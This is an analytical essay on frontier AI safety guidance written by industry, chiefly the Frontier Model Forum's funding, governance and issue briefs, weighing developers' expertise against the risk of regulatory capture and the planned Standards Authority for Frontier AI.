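# Industry-written guidance on frontier AI safety: its purpose, its credibility and the risk of regulatory capture

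## Who publishes frontier AI safety briefs, and what the briefs contain

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models also write guidance on how to test them for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and respond to worrying test results. Some of this guidance comes from single companies, and the rest comes from developer consortia, which AI companies found, fund and govern to act together on a shared matter. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. It usually publishes issue briefs.

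An issue brief is a short public paper that explains a safety question or describes current practice. A brief for newcomers is called a primer. Briefs can look like research papers, but they seldom contain new data, while a research paper reports a method and results in enough detail for other researchers to check them. A brief also differs from a standard, which is a written specification that a recognised body adopts under set rules of procedure, and from a law, which binds everyone it covers and is enforced by courts or agencies. A brief typically recommends best practices, meaning ways of working that its authors favour, but nobody has to follow them unless a law, a contract or a public commitment adopts them. The Frontier Model Forum writes partly for people who could adopt its recommendations. When Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the Forum named AI safety standards bodies and the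 general public among the audiences it wanted to inform.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The four founders announced the Forum in a joint statement in July 2023, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, with four objectives: safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge with governments and others, and support for applications such as cancer detection. Support for applications is no longer among the core mandates in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, which are to identify best practices and support standards development, advance the science of AI safety and security, and help information move between companies, governments, academics and civil society. The Forum concentrates on severe risks to public safety, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and advanced cyberattacks.

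In US law the Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, named after the subsection of the tax code that exempts groups such as business leagues and chambers of commerce from income tax. The IRS, the US tax authority, defines a business league as an association of persons that exists to promote their common business interest. Under the IRS's *Exemption requirements*, a league must work to improve conditions in one or more lines of business and receive meaningful support from its members. It may lobby on matters relevant to its purpose without losing its exemption, although the Forum states that it does not lobby. Charities fall under 501(c)(3), which limits political activity more tightly. An organisation's 501(c)(6) status is only limited evidence of its motives, because professional associations share it and the IRS test allows an organisation to show that it advances "the interests of the community"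 instead of those of a trade.

Member firms' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025. The Forum's first tax return, reproduced on the website Siviq, covers July 2023 to June 2024. Membership dues made up $2,000,000 of the $2,001,096 in total revenue. The Forum spent about half of that revenue, including roughly $402,000 on staff, $202,000 on lawyers and $165,000 on advertising. It did not publish a fee schedule with these figures, but both years come to $500,000 a firm if the four founders paid for the first and all six members for the second. The return also shows that the Forum was still owed exactly $500,000 at the end of June 2024, which would match one firm's fee.

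These sums are small for the task. The Forum hired its executive director, Chris Meserole, in October 2023 and a second employee in March 2024. An office that small cannot run large experiments on frontier models, so the technical substance of a brief has to come mostly from member companies' employees. The Forum describes its own method in much the same way. It also manages the AI Safety Fund, a separate $12 million fund for outside research, with contributions from the four founding firms and several philanthropic donors.

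Each voting member appoints one director to the board. The annual report gives these titles for the six directors:

- Amazon: Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML (machine learning)
- Anthropic: Head of Global Affairs
- Google DeepMind: Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs
- Meta: Director AI Policy and Governance
- Microsoft: Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer
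- OpenAI: Head of National Security Policy

Four of the six job titles are in policy or in public or global affairs, and none is in research, so the board looks more like a trade association's than a scientific institute's. The titles are weaker evidence about who writes the briefs, because the company directors worked an average of one hour a week for the Forum in its first year, according to its tax return. The return lists four of the five voting board members at the time as independent. On that form, "independent" refers to payments from the organisation itself, so an employee of a member company can qualify. The founders had also promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but neither the governance statement on the Forum's mission page nor the annual report mentions one.

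The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies near the technical frontier. For membership purposes, it defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. This test is deliberately loose and admits companies somewhat behind the leader. The Forum's *Membership* also requires applicants to publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, show that their internal safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and commit to at least three years of financial support.

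Six firms have met these conditions: the four founders, Amazon and Meta. It is slightly unclear whether Meta is still a member. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* named all six as member companies in May 2026. That November, the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* announced a scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards (covered by Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*, November 10, 2026). It quoted executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, but nobody from Meta. The May list is the better evidence, because the November announcement did not list members and a company can decline to supply a quotation for many reasons. If Meta's three-year commitment began when it joined, it runs until May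 2027.

### What the Forum publishes

By September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports. The reports mostly concern frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. The Forum also listed five responses to US government requests for comment and one appearance before a congressional subcommittee.

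The briefs fall into roughly five kinds, by title and subject. A few could sit in more than one row.

| Kind of brief | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and explanations | 5 | Red teaming, or deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave (2023); how to measure training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model (2024); the components of a safety framework (2024); how far a model's written reasoning lets people monitor it (2026); information sharing and incidents (2026) |
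| Taxonomies | 4 | Safety tests before release (2024); biological safety tests (2024); tiers for disclosing the results of biological tests (2025); safeguards against biological misuse (2025) |
| Thresholds | 2 | Thresholds in safety frameworks generally (2025); thresholds for biological risk (2025) |
| Descriptions of practice | 5 | Safety evaluations (2024); security (2024); AI for cyber defence (2024); security for AI agents (2026); tests in several languages (2026) |
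| Statements of a threat | 2 | Adversarial distillation, the unauthorised use of one model's outputs to train another (2026); AI agents together with biological tools (2026) |

The taxonomies and thresholds all date from December 2024 to July 2025, and both threat papers date from 2026. Eight of the 18 titles contain the word "preliminary", "early" or "emerging". The technical reports cover some of the same topics at greater length, with volumes on capability assessments, risk taxonomy and thresholds, mitigations, third-party assessments, and advanced cyber risks.

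The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) prepares briefs differently depending on the subject. For biology, it held bi-monthly working-group meetings with biosafety experts from inside and outside its member firms, and these fed into three briefs. The briefs record where the firms agree, but it is harder to tell how far the outside experts agreed with them. In its annual report, the Forum describes the paper on disclosure tiers as "preliminary thinking across FMF member firms" about what to tell the public, what to share only with trusted experts and what to keep private. It describes the paper on biosafety thresholds as highlighting an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological capabilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

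Even a brief that mainly defines terms can include advice to lawmakers. In its May 2026 paper on incidents, the Frontier Model Forum separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, and incident response is the work of containing the damage. These distinctions are useful. The Forum also recommends how governments should write reporting rules. It favours narrow and specific definitions of a reportable incident, "developed with input and insights from those who will be obligated to report". It recommends that near misses be reported mostly through voluntary channels and that deadlines leave time for thorough analysis. There are decent arguments for each recommendation, since too many trivial reports can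 obscure the serious ones. But the Forum's members are among the firms that would have to report, and each recommendation would lighten their duty. They therefore have a conflict of interest in the standard sense of a stake in the outcome that could bias an author's judgement, whether or not it does.

### An example: the July 2024 brief on safety evaluations

The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* is a typical brief. Safety evaluations test what harm a model could do or help someone do. Most other safety measures depend on these tests, so briefs about them are influential. The Forum begins by admitting that the measurement of AI safety is immature and that researchers have little scientific consensus to draw on. It then offers practices that it says people in the field are starting to agree on.

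The material in the brief came from interviews and workshops with safety experts at the member firms. The brief is the first in a series that, according to the Forum, will reflect comments from outside researchers "where possible". It was meant to document practices across the member firms rather than identify what an ideal tester would do. It does not attribute any practice to a particular company or report any trial of whether the practices work.

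There are six recommendations. Three deal with the design and analysis of tests:

- Testers should draw on experts in the relevant field throughout, so that a test of biological risk, for example, rests on a detailed account of how someone might actually cause harm. Where scientists disagree about a risk, testers should bring in a range of views.
- They should test whole systems as well as the models underneath. A deployed product usually wraps a model in filters and other safeguards, and the two can behave differently.
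- They should consider measuring marginal risk, meaning the danger that a system adds to what people can already do without it. The Forum's illustration is a request for instructions on making explosives. A web search may also turn these up, so the test should ask how much the AI system supplies beyond the search.

Two more recommendations concern how to run tests. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the result a great deal, so testers should give a model the same task in many forms, possibly using software to generate the variants. They should also test both ordinary use, to find harms that arise without ill intent, and deliberate attacks, to find what malicious people might extract.

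The Forum takes more care over its sixth recommendation, on disclosure, than over the others. Publishing a test's data and methods lets other people reproduce it and judge whether its conclusions follow. It can also spread hazardous information, help dishonest developers game the test, and let the questions leak into the training data of later models, which would then score well from memory. As a compromise, the Forum proposes publishing some of the prompts and withholding the rest.

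All this is sensible, and a university laboratory might well have produced a similar list, but the wording is soft. The word "must" never appears, and most of the advice is about what testers "should" do. The Forum qualifies its advice on marginal risk twice, writing that evaluations "in many cases" should "consider" measuring it. Its strongest word is "essential", which it applies to testing systems as well as models and to testing both ordinary use and attacks.

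The omissions matter more than the tone. The Forum does not say whether the developer or someone independent should run the tests. It sets no minimum number of prompts or hours of expert effort, and it does not define a dangerous score or specify what must happen after a bad result. A company that tested a model for an afternoon and one that tested for three months could both claim, with some justification, to have followed most of the advice.

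The gap is widest on marginal risk. The result of a marginal risk test depends on the baseline, because a model that adds a lot compared with a web search may add very little compared with a rival model already on the market. If each developer measures against the latest rival, every release can seem to add little danger while the total grows. The Forum recognises that the baseline is contentious and would ideally like scientists and other interested parties to discuss it openly, but it does not choose one. It calls the list preliminary and incomplete, and it later addressed some of the missing subjects in briefs on thresholds and disclosure in early 2025 and a technical report on third-party assessments that August.

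### Wider bodies and the question of capture

Other organisations with broader membership also publish guidance on AI. In 2023 the Forum's founders pointed to two of them, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that includes companies, universities and civil society groups, and MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics known for its shared performance tests. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that a newer group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, began in July 2026 with about two dozen members and had more than 120 within days. The group posted its first proposal, a confidential channel for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, on a public website and asked for comments before anything was final. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined, and ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's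 Google and Microsoft?* noted a similar absence from an earlier group, the AI Alliance. The Forum has far fewer members, but they are the companies with the most direct knowledge of the models. The Open Secure AI Alliance's wide membership also doesn't make it independent of industry, since Nvidia, Cisco and three other technology companies led the drafting of its proposal.

The Forum also differs from a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes and enforces binding rules for its members, sometimes under government supervision. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies also hope to launch a body of this kind by early 2027. It would be modelled on FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, but would have no government oversight. The Forum has no comparable power over its members, and its briefs have influence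 only if other people choose to use them.

Critics worry that this influence could lead to regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered away from the public interest and towards that of the regulated industry. An industry that controls the technical information regulators rely on can shape their decisions without bribes or private meetings, a route known as information capture.

There are three main views of the briefs, which differ in how seriously they take the risk of regulatory capture and what they propose to do about it. The first is that developers are the best people to write the guidance, since they have the models, the test results and the staff who understand them. The second is that such guidance lets an industry shape its own regulation, however accurate each paper may be. The third is that industry can write the drafts, provided that a public body competent to reject them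 makes the decision.

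## The case for developers writing the guidance

The companies that train frontier models are usually the first to learn what those models can do. They have the unreleased versions, the records of customer use and the computers to run a test thousands of times. Supporters of developer-written guidance begin their case with this advantage. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists the main safety tasks. Developers have to check training data for security flaws, research how to control models, harden them against jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and monitor for illicit use. They also have to tell the public about risks and give governments usage data and models to test. For each task, he writes, "only a frontier model developer could take primary responsibility".

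The policy researcher Dean Ball wants independent private bodies to write the rules for developers, rather than developers writing their own. But he carefully sets out the premises about expertise, speed and coordination, and people who favour developer-written guidance rely on much the same ones.

### Expertise and speed

A company may be the only one able to do a job and still not be the right one to set the standard for it. Only a restaurant can keep its own kitchen clean, for example, but others write the hygiene rules. Governments can also hire people who understand frontier models, or require companies to hand over test results. The UK government's AI Security Institute has hired such people. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) draws on three years of testing models to give its view of the practices developers most urgently need. Ball concedes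 in a footnote that, by most accounts, the UK and US institutes have recruited able experts, so he leaves recruitment off his list of problems specific to government.

The reply is that outside experts still depend on the companies. The AI Security Institute did its testing in partnership with industry, and it warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, when few outsiders can see the model. Testing is also expensive. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US testing organisation in July 2026 and wrote that its funding would "likely mostly come from industry", because it would need to attract top technical staff and pay for large amounts of computing (quoted in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

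These are good reasons to give outsiders access and a budget, but neither requires developers to write the guidance. A public body could raise the money through a levy and get access through a law. Developers' expertise is therefore a strong reason to consult them, but a weaker reason to let them decide what the guidance recommends.

Speed is another argument for having developers write the guidance. Several laws and bills defined frontier models by fixed characteristics, often the amount of computing used in training. Developers then began to get large improvements from extra training after the main run, which produced "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering. According to Ball, many of the thresholds would have missed these models even though they were plainly at the frontier. He adds that developers now adjust their models almost weekly. If a regulator needs a year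 to amend a rule, the new version will often be outdated by the time it takes effect.

Legislators can get around this problem by writing a general duty into law and leaving the technical detail to guidance that an agency can revise quickly. Developers' own practices haven't kept up especially well either. The AI Security Institute believes recent progress has "outpaced several practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems". The Frontier Model Forum took 13 months to follow its July 2024 brief on evaluations with a report on third-party assessments. That compares well with formal rulemaking, which can take years, but a public institute can match it by publishing guidance online.

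Developers can publish a tentative view early in non-binding guidance and correct it easily, whereas a mistaken regulation can stay in force for years. But any non-binding guidance has this advantage, whoever writes it, and the UK institute says that it isn't seeking to mandate anything either.

### Comparison, competition and criticism

Shared vocabulary is a more modest benefit, though probably an underrated one. If two companies each announce that a model is below their "threshold" for biological risk, nobody can compare the announcements without knowing whether both companies mean the same thing by "threshold". The Forum's taxonomies and definitions are meant to help. Meserole, in *Annual Letter from the Executive Director*, also credits the Forum with "a key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks". When several companies publish such frameworks under similar headings, readers can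 at least compare them.

People who agree on terms may still measure things differently. For example, the baseline for marginal risk is still unsettled. A defender of the briefs can fairly answer that people have to agree on what to measure before they can agree on how to measure it, and that the Forum has made a start. The harder problem is that some definitions, such as what counts as a reportable incident, determine how much work a company has to do.

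Industry-written guidance could also ease the competitive pressure to cut testing short. If two developers could each spend two more months testing a new model, but only one did, it would lose customers to the other. Each might accept the delay if its rival did too, but neither wants to wait alone. An agreed minimum of safety work would let both wait without either falling behind. The industry's leaders talk as though they are in roughly this position. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development, and Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman all supported the sentiment, as The Straits Times reported.

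A minimum that nobody enforces doesn't remove the incentive to skip safety work. The company that skips the two months still gains the customers, and developers outside the agreement never promised anything. A minimum can also become a maximum, if a company that used to do more finds that it can do less and still call its work best practice. The usual reply is that companies will comply to protect their reputations. Ball expects developers to depend heavily on their reputations when they sell to large corporate customers, especially in regulated industries, and a published minimum gives those customers something to ask about. This seems right, but customers can only punish a company for skipping safety work if they can find out that it did.

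The argument from publication is stronger. Guidance that stays inside a company can be wrong for years without anyone outside noticing. Publishing it also lets outsiders build on it, as happened recently with developers' "model specs", documents that describe how a company intends its models to behave. Once several developers had released theirs, *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026), published by the non-profit Safe AI Forum, could propose a taxonomy of them, advise companies on how to write and apply one, and list eight open problems. The paper notes that little independent guidance on the subject existed before. Outsiders can evidently write best-practice guidance, but on this subject they had written little until developers published something to work from.

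Companies still choose what to release. Because the Forum's briefs leave out the underlying test results, a critic can dispute a recommendation but can't check the experience that led to it. Partial disclosure is better than none, and critics have made use of it. But a law requiring publication would bring the same benefit without letting companies choose what to release.

### Why competitors use an intermediary

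If a developer discovers a jailbreak that probably works on its rivals' models too, warning them makes everyone safer, but its lawyers may object. US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts can treat an exchange of commercially sensitive information as evidence of such an agreement. Safety information is often commercially sensitive. For example, rivals who are warned about what an unreleased model can do also learn what is coming and perhaps when.

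An intermediary can reduce this risk by limiting the exchange to agreed subjects, removing details that a rival could use commercially and keeping a record of what the companies share. Ball thinks developers are unlikely to share such information directly, and he points to the Frontier Model Forum as a body that already acts as an intermediary.

The Forum announced its information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Meserole describes it as the first of its kind, covering "vulnerabilities, threats, and concerning capabilities unique to frontier AI". The jailbreak above would be a vulnerability. A criminal group trying to misuse several companies' models would be a threat, and a concerning capability might be a new model's unexpected skill at breaking into computer networks. The Forum also built a mechanism for sharing this information securely.

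Ball accepts that a government agency could do this instead, but companies would have to trust it not to use the information against them or let another regulator do so. He thinks a "demonstrably neutral" private body is somewhat better placed. The Forum may well treat its members evenly, but they fund and govern it, so it is not neutral between them and the public. Companies would also rather withhold some of the information that a regulator most needs. Still, a company that expects punishment for every disclosure will disclose less, and a private channel for early warnings is useful even if a public one exists.

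An intermediary does not make every kind of cooperation legal, because trade associations can break antitrust law too. Warning rivals about a jailbreak is easy to justify legally. An agreement to delay new models is much harder to justify because it restricts what customers can buy, yet the argument from competition seems to call for such an agreement. In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. They could choose between calling this ordinary safety cooperation, which existing principles can already distinguish from collusion, and calling it conduct that needs special protection.

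*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that some senators had already tried to provide this protection through a defense bill. Such an exemption would help the companies cooperate, but it would also weaken one of the main reasons for having a private intermediary, because the companies could then talk to one another directly.

### Ball's argument for private regulators

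Critics of industry guidance usually worry that companies will capture the regulator. Ball agrees that they might, and argues that this risk counts against having a single government regulator for AI. He draws on public choice economics, which studies officials, lobbyists and politicians as people with incentives of their own. He describes information capture, in which officials deal every day with companies that know far more than they do and find it hard not to defer to them.

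Groups other than AI companies could also capture a regulator. AI threatens the income of groups such as teachers, doctors, lawyers, financial firms and media companies, which Ball counts among the most powerful interest groups in American politics. A central regulator would give all of them one place to lobby. Lawyers, for example, might lobby for a rule requiring a licensed lawyer to review any legal advice an AI system gives. Ball regards such conflicts as political and thinks legislatures should settle them openly instead of passing them to an agency that is supposed to be technical.

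Ball also has practical doubts. Government agencies tend to adopt new technology late, and he thinks that governing AI will require a lot of AI. Congress may not pay for the work either. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips. The controls have often had bipartisan support, but the bureau lacks the money to enforce them properly and relies on outdated computer systems.

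His alternative is a market in regulation:

1. A legislature creates a government commission, which licenses several private bodies to write standards and check that developers meet them. Each applicant must have technical and legal credibility and "demonstrated independence from industry".
2. A developer that wants certification chooses one of these bodies. Joining is voluntary.
3. The private body audits the developer once a year and can withdraw the certificate.
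4. A certified developer gains protection from tort liability, meaning lawsuits for damages, when somebody else misuses its model and causes harm. It loses the protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The commission audits the private bodies in turn and can revoke the licence of one that neglects its work.

Developers may pick the most lenient regulator. Ball's safeguard is that when a private regulator loses its licence, all the developers it certified lose their legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives each developer a reason to avoid a lax regulator. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and reserves it for serious misconduct. It may be too blunt to use, because a commission might well hesitate to expose several large companies to lawsuits over a failure at one of them, and a lenient regulator could count on that hesitation.

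Companies and other interest groups could also try to capture the commission. Ball would give it no broad power to make rules, which leaves less to capture. He claims only that competition among private regulators mitigates these problems "imperfectly". He also expects some of the private bodies' staff to come from AI companies, and some may still have money invested there. He suggests making them sell those holdings, keeping recent industry employees off the boards and capping the share of staff with an industry background. People harmed by someone's misuse of a certified model would also have fewer companies to sue, which is a substantial drawback of the scheme.

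Ball shows that public regulators have weaknesses too, so the risk of capture alone does not settle who should write the rules. But his proposal gives little support to guidance written by a developer consortium such as the Frontier Model Forum, which would almost certainly fail his test of independence.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In September 2026, the case for developer-written guidance became a plan for a new institution. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the talks on September 15 and traced the idea to Hassabis's July proposal, which was modeled on FINRA. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes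 Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead on their own, possibly before the end of the year. The body's provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The fullest public account of the plan's details is in Chinese, by 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, who relays The Information's reporting. The Authority would have four main tasks:

- support testing by third parties before a developer releases a model
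- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made
- accredit independent auditors.

The Frontier Model Forum has published papers on several of these subjects, but the Authority could also say who counts as a qualified auditor and which models need evaluation.

The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order. Stan reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and 李 attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, adds that Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. The White House then told the three companies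 to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. Meanwhile, Congress was progressing slowly ahead of the November elections.

This history is some evidence against the suspicion that the companies designed the Authority to escape public oversight, since they asked for oversight first. It does not show that they would have accepted a strong regulator. Companies in the industry also have different interests. The Frontier Model Forum listed Meta as a member in May 2026, and four months later Meta's chief executive was reportedly lobbying against a body that three of the Forum's founders wanted.

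Much about the Authority was still undecided in late September. The working group had not settled whether the Authority should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up, 李 reports, and wanted to add tests to those it already runs. The group had no agreed rules for membership, and Stan notes that the plan's enforcement powers were unclear. Possible leaders included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and President Biden's former science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, but the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

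The definition of a frontier model was also undecided, and rivals have the most reason to care about it. The planners did not expect to evaluate Meta or most developers of open models (those anyone can download and modify) in the first round. The Authority could add them later if their models passed a capability threshold that it would set itself. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he agreed that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. The companies could answer that small developers benefit from being left out at first, but those developers could reasonably object that they might later have to meet standards their largest competitors wrote without them.

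Some supporters of private standards want the standard-setters to be more independent of the companies. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator that the White House controls. This position is close to Ball's, and a body that three developers found and fund would satisfy it only if they gave up control of the standards.

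The government soon took up part of the same agenda. On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the companies' joint commitment with the White House in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation, though one that left questions unanswered.

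Independent audits raise the questions of what auditors should check and who is qualified to do it. The three companies had planned for their Authority to answer these questions. The AI Security Institute may also work on them. It said in October that it would work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards.

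## The case that industry guidance leads to regulatory capture

Rules about what auditors must check or which incidents companies must report cost some companies money and save money for others. Critics of industry guidance therefore worry about what happens when officials base rules on an industry brief, even if the brief is accurate and well-intentioned. Scholars have given three main accounts of how an industry gets the regulation it wants, and a safety brief would play a different role in each.

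### How small groups beat large ones

In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) described how industries can benefit from the state's power to coerce, which no company has on its own. An industry may want the state to give it cash, limit new competitors, suppress substitute products (as butter producers would like it to do with margarine) or help fix prices. Stigler thought established firms would usually prefer limits on entry to cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. He concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

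Voters put up with this because they usually have too little to gain from objecting. Stigler estimated that quotas on imported oil raised Americans' fuel costs by at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 a person. Few people will study oil policy to save $25, but the quotas were valuable enough to refiners to justify permanent lobbying. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries will face determined opposition from all of them and earn little gratitude for it. ProMarket (2021) explains that Stigler also drew on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a small group of producers can organise and share the costs more easily than a scattered public can.

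The Frontier Model Forum is a very compact group, and the public has no equivalent body that reads papers on near-miss reporting. But a brief cannot coerce anyone, so Stigler's mechanism could work through one only if a legislature or agency adopted its recommendations and the resulting rule suited the Forum's members better than the rule they would otherwise have faced.

For capture to occur, the opposition would also have to be weak. Stigler found that US states with a lot of livestock began licensing vets later than other states did. Farmers were the vets' main customers and had good reason to resist. AI policy as a whole has plenty of organised opponents, including Meta and Nvidia in the dispute over the Standards Authority. Far fewer people will fight over the baseline for a test of marginal risk, so the theory fits technical details better than headline policy.

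Stigler's article is better at explaining why capture might happen than at showing how often it does. A second ProMarket essay, written for the article's fiftieth anniversary, lists five weaknesses in it, starting with overclaiming. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article doesn't use the phrase "regulatory capture".

### Control of information

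Companies have most of the facts that officials need. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the law professor Wendy Wagner describes how companies can gain influence by supplying too much information. Neither Congress nor the courts require anyone to filter what goes into a US rulemaking, so participants err on the side of sending too much. For example, a company that may later challenge a rule in court has a reason to put every possible objection on the record. In a 2011 summary, Wagner adds that some legal doctrines meant to bring decisions into the open have made this worse, because they reward participants for overwhelming the agency with complex material. As a result, only well-informed insiders can follow the decision.

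The Forum's briefs don't fit this account well. There are too few of them to overwhelm an agency, and a short summary is easier to follow than most of what an agency receives. To contribute to this kind of capture, a brief would have to add to a body of material already too large for officials to get through, or turn a public question into one so technical that only insiders can argue about it. The second is more plausible. For example, whether companies must report near misses is partly a question of how much risk other people should bear. Once it becomes a discussion of how to classify events, most civil society groups have no one who can take part.

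People who write about AI usually use "information capture" more broadly, to include withholding information as well as supplying too much of it. The briefs fit this broader meaning better. Without the test results behind the Forum's advice, an official can't see how often evaluations have missed something dangerous. If nobody else has published an alternative, the official must either accept the advice or start from nothing. This amounts to capture only if the official has no other way to get the results and the results would have changed the decision. A government with its own testers, like the UK's, is less exposed to this risk.

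### A shared outlook

The law professor James Kwak, who studied financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, described cultural capture, in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does. This can happen openly, without bribes or threats. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) describes three channels, drawn from Kwak's work and related research: regulators may identify with people in the industry as members of the same group, know and like them, or defer to their status.

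For a brief to work in this way, it would have to change what officials regard as normal. An official who spends two years in workshops with developers, using the Forum's vocabulary, may come to think it normal for a developer to set its own danger thresholds and eccentric to require a licence. The source of the brief would also have to matter. If the same text from a small charity could have persuaded the same official, the publisher's status did not cause the change.

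Cultural capture is hard to distinguish from persuasion. An official who agrees with developers that tests should cover whole systems as well as the underlying models may be right. Kwak's account is most useful where officials accept a view without examining it, but outsiders can seldom tell when that has happened.

### What interviews and news stories can show

Wei and colleagues came closest to studying these channels directly in AI. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with AI policy experts, among them a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics and people at think tanks in the US, UK and EU. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI at the time.

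| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and options officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and informational events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping university research, often through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
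| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for expertise or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

The flood of material that Wagner described ranks last. Only one expert raised it, pointing to the many industry comments on a voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), by other researchers, is a later study of public comments. Kwak's theory also gets mixed support. Status came up in seven interviews, and one expert described executives who dismiss outside specialists as "old" and praise "the builders" who supposedly understand the technology. But nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry, as Kwak says they did with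 finance.

Agenda-setting is the channel closest to what briefs do. The experts' examples included Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an early frontier AI framework, and the voluntary commitments that companies made at the White House in 2023. A think-tank executive said that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation. An expert at a technical research organisation said that "By far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus", because governments often defer to it. The Forum presented its paper on biological thresholds as something close to industry consensus. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting isn't always harmful, and that self-regulation can often do good.

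Interviews record what people believe, so the strong agreement among these experts (15 out of 17) does not show how often agenda-setting changes a law. The researchers did not choose the experts at random, and found some of them through personal referrals. They approached nobody who worked at a developer of general-purpose AI, which avoided self-serving denials but also excluded the people most likely to know why a company published something. Showing the experts a list of mechanisms may also have prompted some of their answers. Most of the experts did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many were uneasy about the industry's influence.

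The interviews are also nearly three years old. In early 2024 none of the experts thought that companies were trying to capture the institutions that govern AI, as opposed to the content of the rules. By September 2026 three developers were planning their own body to accredit auditors.

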